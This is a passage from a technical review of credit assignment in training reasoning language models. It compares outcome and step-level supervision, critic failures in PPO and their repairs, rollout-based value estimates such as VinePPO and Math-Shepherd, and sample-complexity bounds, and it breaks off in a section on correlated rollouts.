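In resampling, the researcher cuts off a chain that the model wrote and has the model write new endings, so the model never has to continue from text it didn't write. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 131 mathematics questions and generating 32 rollouts from each cut. The model was right 50.3% of the time when it started from the question alone, 38.3% when it continued from the first 30% of one of its own wrong chains, and 70.3% when it continued from the first 30% of a correct one.

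Good and bad openings thus differed by 32 points, with most of the chain still to come. About two dozen verdicts would be enough to tell whether they came from a good or a bad opening, with a total error of 0.1. The effect of an actual early mistake may be larger, because a chain that fails in the end can be sound for its first 30%. However, the model still recovered from bad openings in more than a third of its attempts.

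Kim and colleagues then trained the model to recover from errors by starting reinforcement learning from the openings of its rare wrong answers to easy questions. After this training, starting from the first 30% of a wrong chain reduced accuracy only from 53.4% to 46.9%. Correct openings also helped less than before, raising accuracy to 65.5%. The accuracy gap between correct and wrong openings shrank from 32 points to under 19, whereas ordinary training on questions of medium difficulty widened it to 36.

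η is therefore not a fixed property of reasoning, since training can make a chain heal more or less readily. Learning to recover improves the success rate while reducing what the outcome reveals about the opening. Here, weaker evidence about early steps accompanies better performance, and a fading signal alone does not indicate that training has gone wrong.

Liao and colleagues found a stronger association between the first step and the result. They generated 64 chains for each of 60 competition questions and made the model answer immediately after its first step. Among questions with mixed results, chains whose immediate answer was wrong had a final accuracy 40% lower on average than the others. The drop was 43% for the hardest group of questions and 33% for the easiest. This association is harder to interpret because the immediate answer can be wrong simply because a sound first step has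 not yet finished the problem, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of an early error.

### Which steps influence the answer

Most individual sentences have little effect on the result, even without a long chain to dilute their effect. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) divided chains into chunks and measured how much each one raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer. Most chunks added little or nothing, and only 4% raised the probability by more than 0.5. Longer chains contained a smaller share of these high-gain chunks. Training that penalised excess length, mainly in the low-gain chunks, shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 56% on average across six benchmarks, while accuracy rose by about four points.

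Counting steps may therefore overstate how hard credit assignment is. A chain of 300 sentences might contain only a few choices that affect whether the answer is correct. The task is then to find those choices, and the number of sentences between them and the answer may be a poor measure of how much the signal has weakened.

Which steps appear influential depends on whether the model may continue reasoning after them. *Thought Anchors* examined 20 chains, one right and one wrong for each of ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. When the researchers cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately, calculations shifted the answers most. When the model could finish the chain, in 100 rollouts for each condition, plans and backtracking had more influence than calculations. A calculation may be essential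 to the answer, but if it is missing and the plan already calls for it, the model will usually do it a few sentences later. The measure of Li and colleagues resembles asking for an immediate answer, so it probably favours calculations too.

The original idea may persist even when a rollout begins with a different sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that the content of a deleted sentence often reappears later in the chain, a property it calls resilience. It therefore measures a sentence's importance only in continuations where that content never appears. Otherwise, a sentence can look unimportant because the model has many chances to write it again.

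A model may repeat an error after someone deletes it from the reasoning chain. For example, a model that tends to compute 8 × 15 as 110 might do so again. The prefixes with and without the error would then lead to the same wrong answer, so comparing their outcomes would not help identify the faulty step. The comparison also fails when the model corrects its own error, because both prefixes then lead to the right answer.

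### Accuracy as chains get longer

As the number of steps a task requires grows, accuracy in a brittle chain falls by a constant proportion per step and tends to zero, while accuracy in a healing chain levels off, at 37.5% in Emadi's example.

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured such curves for three kinds of task with 5 to 50 required steps: tracking objects on a small grid, updating seven variables, and keeping track of alliances and rivalries among ten agents. It tested five older models, with 40 attempts at each length, but no specialised reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Its formula for accuracy after *N* steps is *r*^*N*, where *r* is the probability of getting a step right when all earlier ones were right. This is the brittle chain with *r* = 1 − *p*.

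Accuracy on the variables task was close to the prediction. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a fitted *r* of 0.987, which implies 52% accuracy at 50 steps, and it achieved 55%. In the alliances task, one wrong relationship spreads to others through the rules, and 1,953 of 2,000 attempts failed. Claude was again the best model, with *r* = 0.863, but its accuracy was only 35% at five steps and 5% at ten.

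The formula fits the grid task less well than Chapra and colleagues suggest. They report that it explains over 90% of the variation in accuracy on the grid and variables tasks. But Claude's accuracy on the grid fell to 8% at 20 steps and then fluctuated between 8% and 20%, while the fitted *r* of 0.929 predicts a decline from 23% at 20 steps to under 3% at 50. A chain that repairs its errors would produce such a floor, but so could lucky guesses.

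Some correct answers were lucky. Across all three tasks, 14.5% of correct answers followed a wrong intermediate step, which could not happen if every wrong step led to a wrong answer. The researchers checked 20 such cases from the alliances task, found no valid alternative route to the answer, and concluded that the models had guessed. They also expect accuracy to fall faster than *r*^*N* because an early error corrupts later steps. But *r* is already conditional on every earlier step being right, so this corruption cannot lower the chance of an error-free chain.

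Errors are hard to repair in these tasks because every update depends on the exact previous state and the models had to write out one state after another. Reasoning models that can reread the question and try another method may behave more like chains that repair their errors, as most of the experiments with planted errors suggest. How easily a model recovers can therefore depend on the kind of task.

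None of these studies estimates η directly for a language model, and neither does Emadi. A direct test would plant the same error with different numbers of steps remaining and record how fast the gap in success rates closes. Kim and colleagues come close, but in their experiment a longer prefix both gives the model more of the wrong reasoning and leaves it fewer steps in which to correct it. The depth curves give a value for η only if we assume that errors persist, so that η equals *r*. On that assumption, with a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would be about 880 steps for the variables task, 156 for the grid and 78 for the alliances.

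## What outcomes reveal when the whole chain is visible

The decay bound applies to an observer who only counts right and wrong answers, but under outcome supervision a learner also sees the steps. Emadi defines outcome supervision as pairing each verdict with the complete chain, leaving out only the labels marking which steps are correct. Emadi argues that the verdict is still the only evidence about a step's validity, so any test must rely on the difference between the outcome distributions.

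This overlooks the information in the visible steps. In Emadi's test, the two hypotheses differ in how often each state occurs right after step *t*, so an observer who saw that state could tell them apart without any verdicts, however far away the answer was. A learner has a harder task because it isn't told in advance which states are good, but it can use where each step led and how other chains fared from the same point.

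### Carrying values back from the end

In the two-state chain that switches state with probability 0.1 at each step, the learner doesn't know which state is "on track", so we call the states A and B. Half of the chains are in each state. How many chains does the learner need to find out which state is better to be in 30 steps before the answer?

Comparing only final results gives a difference of 0.8³⁰, or about 0.12 percentage points, between the success rates of chains that were in A and those that were in B. That difference takes about 2.6 million chains to reach two standard errors.

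The learner can also work backwards. At the last step, the verdicts show that A is the good state. One step earlier, the learner counts how often each state leads to A, which is 90% of the time from A and 10% from B, a gap of 0.8. Every earlier step has a similar gap, and multiplying the 30 gaps gives the difference in value at the start. Every chain contributes to every estimate, so about 70 chains give the same relative precision. The number of chains needed grows linearly with distance, whereas for the direct comparison it grows exponentially.

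This method is temporal difference learning, and *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) shows when it is more accurate than averaging final results. The paper's main example is a shop that tests 100 designs of a web page that all lead to the same checkout page. Suppose the shop shows each design to 1,000 visitors, 10% of them click through to the checkout, and 5% of those buy. Each design then gets about five sales, so an estimate based on sales alone has a standard error of 45%. Multiplying each design's click rate by the purchase rate of all 10,000 checkout visitors reduces the error to about 10%. Any error in the shared purchase rate also cancels when the shop compares two designs, so the method is especially good at estimating differences in value. In a simulation with 120 layers of five states, temporal difference learning reduced the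 mean squared error about fivefold for the values and up to a hundredfold for the differences.

The gain depends on trajectories with different beginnings reaching the same intermediate states. This merging makes the signal decay in Emadi's theorem, but it also gives the learner more data on the states where chains meet. The critical horizon therefore does not limit a learner that can recognise the abstract states. Emadi's conclusion that critics trained on outcomes cannot reliably evaluate steps beyond the horizon follows only for critics that ignore the intermediate states.

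Pooling introduces a bias if the states leave out something that affects the outcome. If one page design misleads visitors and they abandon the checkout more often, the shared purchase rate is wrong for that design. A learner could make the same error with reasoning chains if it treated a cautious chain and an overconfident one as the same state because both had established the same facts.

### Texts that never recur

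Standard language model training uses the whole prefix as the state. Long prefixes almost never recur, so each one in the data has a single continuation and a single verdict. Carrying the value back along that one path only reproduces the verdict, so the method has no advantage over averaging final results. Cheikhi and Russo note that its benefits can vanish for this reason when the state representation is too rich.

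If each state is a whole text, Emadi's theorem implies no decay, but the learner cannot pool its data. Coarser states bring the decay back but also let the learner get around it by pooling data, provided that something maps each text to its state. Emadi leaves learning this mapping from data to future work. A critic network might learn it implicitly by predicting similar values for two differently worded prefixes that both establish that 24 pencils remain.

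In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) tested how much compact states help. In their simplest task, a lock has ten positions, the right action moves to the next position, and a wrong action resets the lock. A small network that received the current position learned the sequence within 30,000 training steps. Another small network that received the list of previous actions had not opened the lock after 800,000 steps.

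They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on three kinds of puzzle. One version continued from its list of moves, and the other received an updated description of the board after each move.

| Puzzle | Accuracy with the list of moves | Accuracy with the current board |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.5% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki | 0.2% | 75.0% |

These gains may not all come from better credit assignment, because a model that sees the board does not have to reconstruct it from the moves. Puzzles also have an obvious compact state. Yuan and Xie suggest that the established lemmas and intermediate results could serve as the state in mathematics, but extracting them from free text is harder than updating a board.

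A model can also apply what it learns near the answer to earlier steps, without seeing the same text again, if the same rule holds in both places. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task where a model is given the links of two chains of *n* points and must name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point, with a reward only for the final answer. They proved that a simplified one-layer model with a slight initial tendency to move forward learns to follow the links in a time that grows roughly as *n*², if a fixed share of the examples start close to the end. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of *n* away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time exponential in *n*.

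Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter language model showed a similar effect on systems of arithmetic equations. Training only on problems of complexity 15 gave 52.9% accuracy on such problems, while training on a mixture of complexities 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. Even a mixture that stopped at complexity 10 gave 91.6%. Including easy problems thus reduced the need for step feedback.

### Fitting step rewards to totals

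Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, gave the best-known theoretical argument that outcomes can be enough. They assume that each step earns a reward and that the data contain all the steps of each chain but only the total reward, *R*. The learner looks for a function *r* that assigns a reward to every pair of a state and an action (here, the next step) and makes this sum over all chains as small as possible:

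sum over chains of (*r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *r*(*s*_*H*, *a*_*H*) − *R*)²

When the learner can see every step of a chain but only the total reward, it can estimate the reward for each step by comparing many chains, much as someone could work out the prices on a menu from a pile of bills that list the dishes but show only the total. The learner then uses these estimates in place of the missing rewards and runs any algorithm designed for step rewards.

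Their theorem limits the error when the fitted function predicts the average total reward of a new policy (a rule for choosing actions, such as an updated model). With high probability, the error is at most a constant times

*H*^(3/2) · √(*C* · log(|𝓡|/δ) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of chains, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. For a fixed error, *n* must grow as *H*³, which is steep but far slower than exponential growth. Doubling the length of the chains therefore requires eight times as many.

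The factor *C*, the state-action concentrability, measures how well the data cover the new policy's behaviour. It is the largest value, over all states and actions, of the probability that the new policy reaches the state and takes the action, divided by the same probability under the policy that produced the data. Trajectory concentrability is the same ratio for complete chains, and it can be much larger. Suppose a chain has 20 choices between two options, the data come from choosing at random, and the new policy always picks the better option. If the state records only the position in the chain, the state-action ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, but the trajectory ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million.

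It is surprising that the smaller ratio is enough, because the fitted function could give one step too much reward and another too little, so that the errors cancel in the data but add up under a new policy. The proof rules this out for states that appear often in the data, because what happens before such a state is independent of what happens after it. If the errors before the state varied from chain to chain, later errors could not consistently cancel them, and the totals would fit badly. A good fit therefore means that the error accumulated before each common state is nearly constant across chains. This argument, like temporal difference learning, needs many chains to pass through the same states.

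*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) establishes how much more data a learner needs when it sees only each chain's total reward. For chains of *H* steps with rewards of up to 1 per step, the learner needs on the order of *H*⁴/ε² chains to come within ε of the best policy. The known minimum when the data include every step's reward is *H*³/ε². The extra factor of *H* appears even in a chain with one state per step, two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so it comes entirely from recording only the sum of the *H* rewards.

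"Process supervision" has a narrow meaning in these theorems. It reveals the separate rewards that make up the total. When only the final answer to a mathematics problem earns a reward, every earlier reward is zero, and revealing those zeros adds nothing. A checker that marks 8 × 15 = 110 as wrong supplies information of another kind, which the equivalence does not cover. (Jia and colleagues have a separate result on using advantages as step rewards.)

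### Whether poor coverage separates the two kinds of supervision

Emadi replies to Jia and colleagues that the equivalence requires bounded concentrability, and that concentrability grows exponentially in deep processes where each step may fail. Their error bound still holds for such processes but is too large to be useful.

The reply applies to brittle chains. If each step in the data has a 1% chance of error, only about 1 in 23,000 chains is still sound after 1,000 steps, whereas a policy that made no mistakes would produce a sound chain every time.

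But the reply doesn't apply to the healing chain Emadi uses to illustrate signal decay. Every transition in that chain has a probability of at least 0.1, so each state appears in the data at least 10% of the time, and each move between states at least 1% of the time. If an action is a move to the next state, *C* is at most 100 at any length. Emadi's simplest bound on η assumes that every state can lead to every other with some minimum probability, and this condition also keeps concentrability bounded.

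Even exponential growth in concentrability does not by itself favour step feedback. Jia and colleagues point out that in the worst case, a learner with step rewards also needs at least on the order of *C*/ε² samples. *C* depends on which chains the data contain, not on how they are labelled. If the data lack the steps that a good policy would take, labelling the other steps does not supply them.

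The same applies when the state is the whole prefix. The last state contains the entire chain, so the state-action ratio at the last step equals the trajectory ratio. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that append tokens to a text. In the example with 20 choices, *C* rises from 2 to about a million. Their theorem therefore guarantees little about outcome supervision for language models, but the same ratio also weakens the corresponding guarantees for step rewards.

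Learning from pass/fail verdicts can require far more chains than learning from step labels when success requires every step to be right. Ren and Xie proved that a learner with a fixed set of chains and pass/fail verdicts may need on the order of 2^*H* chains in this case, even if *C* is at most 2 and the transitions are deterministic. Their proof uses a family of problems, one for each possible sequence of *H* binary choices. For *H* = 20, the learner needs at least 262,144 chains to bring its expected shortfall below one eighth. With a reliable label on every step, a single chain would be enough to identify all 20 right choices, because if a chosen option is labeled wrong, the other must be right.

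This gap arises because nearly all random chains fail, and one can't tell from a failure which choice caused it. The difficulty is therefore much less severe for a model that already gets most steps right. Poor coverage cannot explain the gap, since *C* stays small.

A training procedure can also have the model write new chains as it improves, instead of relying on a fixed set. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies this setting for linear models that write a response of *N* tokens. If the starting model gives the right response with probability α, the number of reward queries needed to make that response reliable grows roughly as 1/α. Reaching responses outside the starting model's range may take a number of queries exponential in *N*. A process reward model can avoid this, because the number of queries then depends on the probabilities of single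 tokens rather than the whole response. A model that picks each of 100 tokens correctly 90% of the time writes the full response only about once in 38,000 attempts.

### When the steps are hidden

In *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026) studied a learner that chooses a policy, runs it and sees only the total reward, not the states the policy visited. They measured performance by regret, the total shortfall over *T* attempts compared with the best policy. They proved that with *A* actions in each state, no algorithm can guarantee regret below about *A*^(*H*/2) · √*T*, even with only two states at each stage.

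Ignoring constants and logarithms, a problem with two actions, two states per stage and 40 stages has regret of at least a million times √*T* when the steps are hidden. If the learner sees the steps and the total reward, an earlier algorithm reduces the factor to 160. With a reward at every step, it is about 13. In this setting, seeing the steps removes the exponential factor, and seeing the individual rewards reduces regret further, but by much less.

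Hiding the intermediate steps does not always make the number of examples needed for learning grow exponentially. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) considers a learner that imitates an expert who writes *T* tokens for each question. For rules of limited complexity (finite VC dimension), the number of examples needed does not depend on *T* if the learner sees the expert's whole chain. If it sees only the last token, the number can grow with *T* at almost any rate from constant to linear, but no faster. The visible steps here demonstrate what to do, whereas a model trained on its own chains has to find out which of its steps were good.

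### An exponential gap with two steps

Outcomes may not be enough to learn from even when the steps are visible and the chain is short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem with known transitions in which learning from total rewards takes a number of attempts exponential in *d*, the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward after each step, existing algorithms need only about *d*²/ε² attempts, where ε is the allowed error. The rewards are generalised linear functions, meaning that a fixed curve transforms a weighted sum of the features.

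A total reward can lack information that its parts contain. Suppose the first of two rewards rises with *x*, which measures how closely an action matches a hidden direction in *d* dimensions. The second falls by the same amount until *x* reaches 0.5, then stays constant. The total is then constant unless *x* exceeds 0.5, which happens less than once in a million random actions when *d* = 100. The first reward alone would give useful information about the direction after every action.

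Emadi describes an exponential separation of this kind as complementary to the decay bound. But a two-step chain leaves almost no room for a signal to fade, and the separation grows with the number of features even when the chain length is fixed. The separation comes from the form of the reward, so it does not support the claim that long chains in particular need step feedback.

Chen and colleagues also have a positive result for longer chains. Their algorithm needs on the order of *C*_cov · *d* · *H*³/ε² attempts, where *C*_cov measures how well the best possible data set could cover all the policies under consideration. The algorithm must estimate rewards and values together, because they show that if it first fits a reward function to the totals and then uses it to explore, it can get stuck where new attempts provide no useful information, and in the worst case it never finds a good policy.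 Jia and colleagues' two-stage recipe avoids this problem because it starts from data with good coverage.

### Feedback on segments

Feedback on segments falls between a single verdict on the whole attempt and a label on every step. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divided each attempt into *m* equal segments and compared two kinds of feedback. One is the segment's total reward *x* plus noise. The other is a thumbs up or down, where the probability of a thumbs up is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

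With thumbs up or down, the regret contains the factor

exp(*H* · *r*_max / 2*m*)

where *r*_max is the largest possible reward for one step. Du and colleagues proved that an exponential factor of nearly this size is unavoidable. It arises because the curve for the probability of a thumbs up is almost flat at both ends. With 100 steps and *r*_max = 0.2, the total can reach 20. An attempt with a total of 19 and one with a total of 20 each get a thumbs down less than once in 100 million times, so the verdicts hardly ever show which is better.

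Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended the analysis to large state spaces described by features. In both works, the minimum regret also contains a factor of √*m*. For 100 steps and *r*_max = 0.2, the two factors are:

| Segments | Exponential factor | Exponential factor × √*m* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 | 22,026 |
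| 2 | 148 | 210 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 17 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 11 |

Adding one verdict halfway through reduces the product about a hundredfold, but the product rises again beyond 20 segments. A verdict on a single step is almost random, since a reward of 0.2 raises the chance of a thumbs up only from 50% to 55%. Liu and colleagues also let the learner set segment boundaries based on what happened in each attempt, and found that equal segments gave the best guarantee.

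When the feedback is a sum, Liu and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the regret that both grow as √*H* and, apart from logarithmic factors, do not depend on the number of segments, *m*. This is compatible with the extra factor of *H* that Ren and Xie found for totals, because the two results assume different noise. Du, Liu and their colleagues add independent noise at each step, so the variance of the total grows as *H*. Ren and Xie allow any reported total between 0 and *H* that is right on average, and its variance can grow as *H*².

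The exponential factor for verdicts is only partly relevant to tasks with a right answer. The learner in these models has to maximise the underlying reward, including differences that barely affect the verdict. If only the chance of a right answer matters, there is nothing worth learning once attempts almost always succeed. The difficulty remains when almost every attempt fails, and extra verdicts on shorter segments can then reveal partial successes. The factor does not depend on a step's distance from the answer, since reversing the order of the steps would leave it unchanged.

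The next table compares these results, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| What the learner sees | Main assumptions | How the cost grows with length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Two hypotheses about step *t*; at most a fraction η of the divergence survives each later step | At least (1/η)^(*H* − *t*) verdicts | Emadi |
| Total reward only | *A* actions, two states per stage | Regret of at least *A*^(*H*/2) · √*T* | Zhuo and colleagues |
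| All steps and the total reward | Rewards add up to at most 1; bounded *C* | *H*³ · *C* chains | Jia and colleagues |
| All steps and the total reward | Rewards of up to 1 per step; bounded *C* | *H*⁴ chains (at least *H*³ with every step's reward) | Ren and Xie |
| All steps and a verdict | Success requires every step to be right; *C* at most 2 | 2^*H* chains in the worst case | Ren and Xie |
| The model's own responses and their outcome rewards | Linear model; right response outside its initial range | Can be exponential in the number of tokens | Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu |
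| All steps and the total reward | Two steps; generalised linear reward with *d* features | Length is fixed; exponential in *d* | Chen and colleagues |
| All steps and a verdict on each of *m* segments | Probability of a thumbs up follows an S-shaped curve | Regret contains exp(*H* · *r*_max / 2*m*) | Du and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| All steps and the total for each of *m* segments | Independent noise at each step; known transitions | Regret grows as √*H*, whatever *m* is | Liu and colleagues |
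| An expert's whole chain | Rules of limited complexity | No growth | Hanneke and colleagues |
| An expert's final token only | Rules of limited complexity | Between constant and linear | Hanneke and colleagues |

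## Estimating the worth of a step from final answers

A step's advantage is the difference between the values of the prefix with and without that step, so any method that estimates prefix values can score steps without judging whether they are valid. Critics and rollouts work this way, while some newer methods skip value estimation and learn from final answers which steps are wrong.

### What goes wrong with critics

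Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains a critic alongside the language model. After each chain, PPO adjusts the critic's prediction at every token based on the result. It then uses these predictions to compute an advantage for each token.

According to Emadi, critics trained on outcomes "collapse" to nearly constant predictions for early steps. Emadi calls this "statistically optimal behavior" rather than a bug, because outcomes contain almost no evidence about steps beyond the critical horizon. Emadi cites Kazemnejad and colleagues for the collapse, but they describe a different failure.

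Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on grade-school and competition mathematics, and estimated the true value of each prefix from 256 rollouts. For the larger model on competition problems, the share of critic predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose slowly to 65% during training. The errors grew towards the end of the chain, whereas a fading signal should make the early steps hardest to predict. They suspect that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied.

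The critic's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in values, whereas a constant prediction would explain none. But when the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, the critic picked the best one only slightly more often than chance (one in five) for most of training. A critic could produce both results by learning how hard each question is but not which step is better. Its small errors at early steps therefore don't prove that it could judge those steps, since early values are still close to the question's average.

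Even so, Emadi's explanation does not fit this failure. The responses had at most 1,024 tokens, and averaging nine rollouts from each prefix identified the best next step with high accuracy, so the final answers still contained evidence that the critic had failed to learn from. The effect of temperature also counts against the explanation. PPO diverged at a sampling temperature of 1.0, while training with rollouts converged faster at higher temperatures, at least over the first third of the run. If a higher temperature had mainly erased the signal, as Emadi conjectures, training with rollouts should have become worse too.

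### Repairing the critic

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied another failure. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model with PPO on problems that need long reasoning, its responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced this to two commonly used settings.

One problem is that developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model trained to score complete responses. Such a model gives low scores to unfinished text, so its predictions rise as a response gets longer, whatever the quality. Every token then looks like an improvement, and the earliest tokens get the most credit because PPO adds up the later improvements. Yuan and colleagues corrected this by holding the language model fixed and training the critic on the results of the language model's responses before the main training began.

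The other setting is a parameter, λ, in the formula for the advantage:

advantage at token *t* = δ_*t* + λδ_(*t*+1) + λ²δ_(*t*+2) + …

Here δ is the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next. At the last token, it is the final reward minus the last prediction. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at token *t*. A smaller λ gives more weight to predictions soon after token *t*. PPO normally uses the same sum to set the critic's training target. With the usual λ of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the target for a token 100 places earlier, so the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions there.

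This decay has the same exponential form as Emadi's bound, but a developer can remove it by setting λ to 1. Yuan and colleagues did this for the critic's target and kept a lower value for the language model's updates. With responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 5.6% with ordinary PPO, 35.8% with GRPO and 41.9% with the repaired critic. With double the length limit, the repaired critic reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. On science questions and programming contests, the two methods scored about the same.

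The best results came from using the critic for more than a baseline. Accuracy was 29.4% with λ = 1 for the language model's updates, 41.3% with λ = 0.95 and 41.9% with λ = 0.99. If the critic's predictions had been constant, a λ of 0.95 would have left almost no credit for any token more than 100 places from the end. A model seems unlikely to have learned long reasoning that way, so the critic's predictions probably carried useful information about intermediate prefixes. By contrast, Kazemnejad and colleagues had found λ = 1 best for their critics, which suggests that those critics were of little use beyond the baseline.

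The evidence for the decaying target as a separate cause is weaker. Yuan and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 29.4% when they removed the separate settings for λ. But that run's AIME and science scores are identical to those of the run with λ = 1 throughout, so the comparison seems to test the λ used for the language model, not the decay in the critic's target.

*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, ByteDance, extended the repair by making λ depend on the length *l* of the response:

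λ = 1 − 1/(α*l*)

If the constant α were 0.05, λ would be 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 60.4% on the 2024 AIME, about ten points more than the best earlier method without a critic. The system also changed other parts of training, such as how it weights long responses and uses correct ones, so not all of this gain is due to the critic. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) still lists the accuracy of the value estimates among the method's open problems.

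Neither ByteDance paper compared the critic's predictions with true step values, so their critics may still have been flat for the earliest steps. But both kept the same source of evidence, and better training alone turned a critic that ruined the model into one that beat critic-free methods. A flat critic is therefore weak evidence for a critical horizon until someone rules out faults in its training.

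Flat predictions would be nearly right for the early part of a healing chain but can be badly wrong for a brittle one, where every broken prefix has a value of zero.

### Rollouts in place of a critic

A program can restart a language model from any prefix of a chain. VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, uses these restarts to replace the critic. It splits each chain at the step boundaries, estimates the value of the prefix at each boundary from nine rollouts, and gives each token the advantage of its step. It then discards the rollouts and trains only on the original chain.

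In one example, the model has to find *g*(4), given that *f*(*x*) = 2*x* − 3 and *g*(*f*(*x*)) = 5 − 4*x*. It should look for the *x* that makes *f*(*x*) equal to 4, but it proposes to calculate *f*(4), and the estimated value falls by 0.6. In another example, two consecutive correct steps in adding fractions receive advantages of −0.3 and +0.4, though Kazemnejad and colleagues remark that neither step is meaningfully wrong or insightful. Chance could account for both scores. An error in the value estimated between the two steps shifts their advantages in opposite directions, and near an even chance of success, an average of nine rollouts has a standard error of 0.17.

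Rollouts made each training iteration slower, but the better advantages more than compensated:

| Model | Time per iteration, PPO | Time per iteration, VinePPO | Updates needed to match PPO's best accuracy | Total time to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters | 80 seconds | 380 seconds | 9 times fewer | 3 times less |
| 7 billion parameters | 312 seconds | 583 seconds | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

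Even a single rollout per prefix worked well, and three and nine worked better. VinePPO also beat GRPO on both sets of problems. PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, so the comparison shows that better credit assignment helped on these short chains.

Doubling the length of a chain roughly quadruples the number of steps that rollouts must generate. If a chain has 100 steps and each rollout is as long as the rest of the chain, nine rollouts from every prefix add up to about 45,000 steps, or 450 times the length of the original chain.

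### Turning rollouts into step labels

Rollouts can also supply labels for a process reward model, which then scores new chains without further sampling. Math-Shepherd is the best-known example. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method at the same time in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*. In both methods, a model completes each prefix several times. Wang and colleagues label a step with the share of completions that are right, while Math-Shepherd labels it as 1 if at least one completion is right and 0 otherwise.

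Math-Shepherd's rule is easy to apply but is an unreliable test of correctness. After the wrong product in the pencil problem (8 × 15 = 110), the value was 0.10, because the model sometimes corrects itself. With eight rollouts, at least one would succeed 57% of the time, and the rule would label the error "correct". With 16 rollouts, this would happen 81% of the time, so more sampling makes the label worse. The rule can also label a sound step as wrong. If a sound prefix of a hard problem has a value of 0.05, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time. The reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested recovered from planted errors on nearly every problem, so the rule would have labelled most of those errors as correct.

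OmegaPRM (Luo et al., 2024) reduces the number of rollouts by using binary search to find the first error. In a 32-step chain with a wrong answer, the search first runs rollouts from the end of step 16. If any of them succeeds, the first error is presumed to come later, and the search moves to step 24. If all of them fail, it moves to step 8. Testing five prefixes is enough to identify one step, so with eight rollouts per prefix, the search needs 40 rollouts instead of the 256 needed to label every step. But each decision uses the same rule as Math-Shepherd, so if a single rollout happens to recover from an earlier error, the basic search moves to the wrong half of the chain and never returns.

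Wang and colleagues found more noise in the labels of early steps, where the model has more opportunities to go wrong or recover before the answer. Their verifier, trained on each step's share of right answers, was better at choosing among several solutions than a verifier trained only on whole solutions, by 0.7 percentage points on grade-school problems and 4.2 on competition problems. The scores of later steps contributed to this improvement, but including the scores of earlier steps could make the choice worse.

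### The answer is still just as far away

A rollout from step *t* must continue to the final answer, so later steps affect its signal about step *t* just as they do in an ordinary chain. Emadi overlooks this when attributing VinePPO's success to reduced "effective depth" and treating rollout labels as inspections inside the chain. Rollouts do have another advantage, which is that they can provide any number of outcomes from exactly the same prefix, while ordinary training data almost never contain more than one.

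The number required depends on the gap between the two values. If both are near 50% and each prefix gets *W* rollouts, the standard error of the estimated difference is √(0.5/*W*). For a gap *d* to reach two standard errors, we need

*W* = 2/*d*²

Telling apart two prefixes whose values differ by 0.2 takes about 50 rollouts per prefix, and a difference of 0.02 takes about 5,000. In Emadi's three-state healing chain, distinguishing "on track" from "fatal error" would take about 40 rollouts per prefix with three steps left and 51,000 with ten steps left. In the brittle chain with a 1% error rate, seven rollouts per prefix would be enough with 100 steps left.

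By this standard, nine rollouts can only resolve gaps of about 0.47 or more. VinePPO works anyway because its estimates are right on average, and their random errors tend to cancel over thousands of steps. A process reward model benefits in the same way when it learns from many similar prefixes. But averaging does not remove systematic errors, such as labelling every repairable mistake as correct.

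### Does similarity between rollouts limit their use?

Emadi argues that additional rollouts soon become worthless because they resemble each other. If the outcomes of any two rollouts have correlation ρ, then *W* rollouts reduce the variance of their average only as much as

*W* / (1 + (*W* − 1)ρ)

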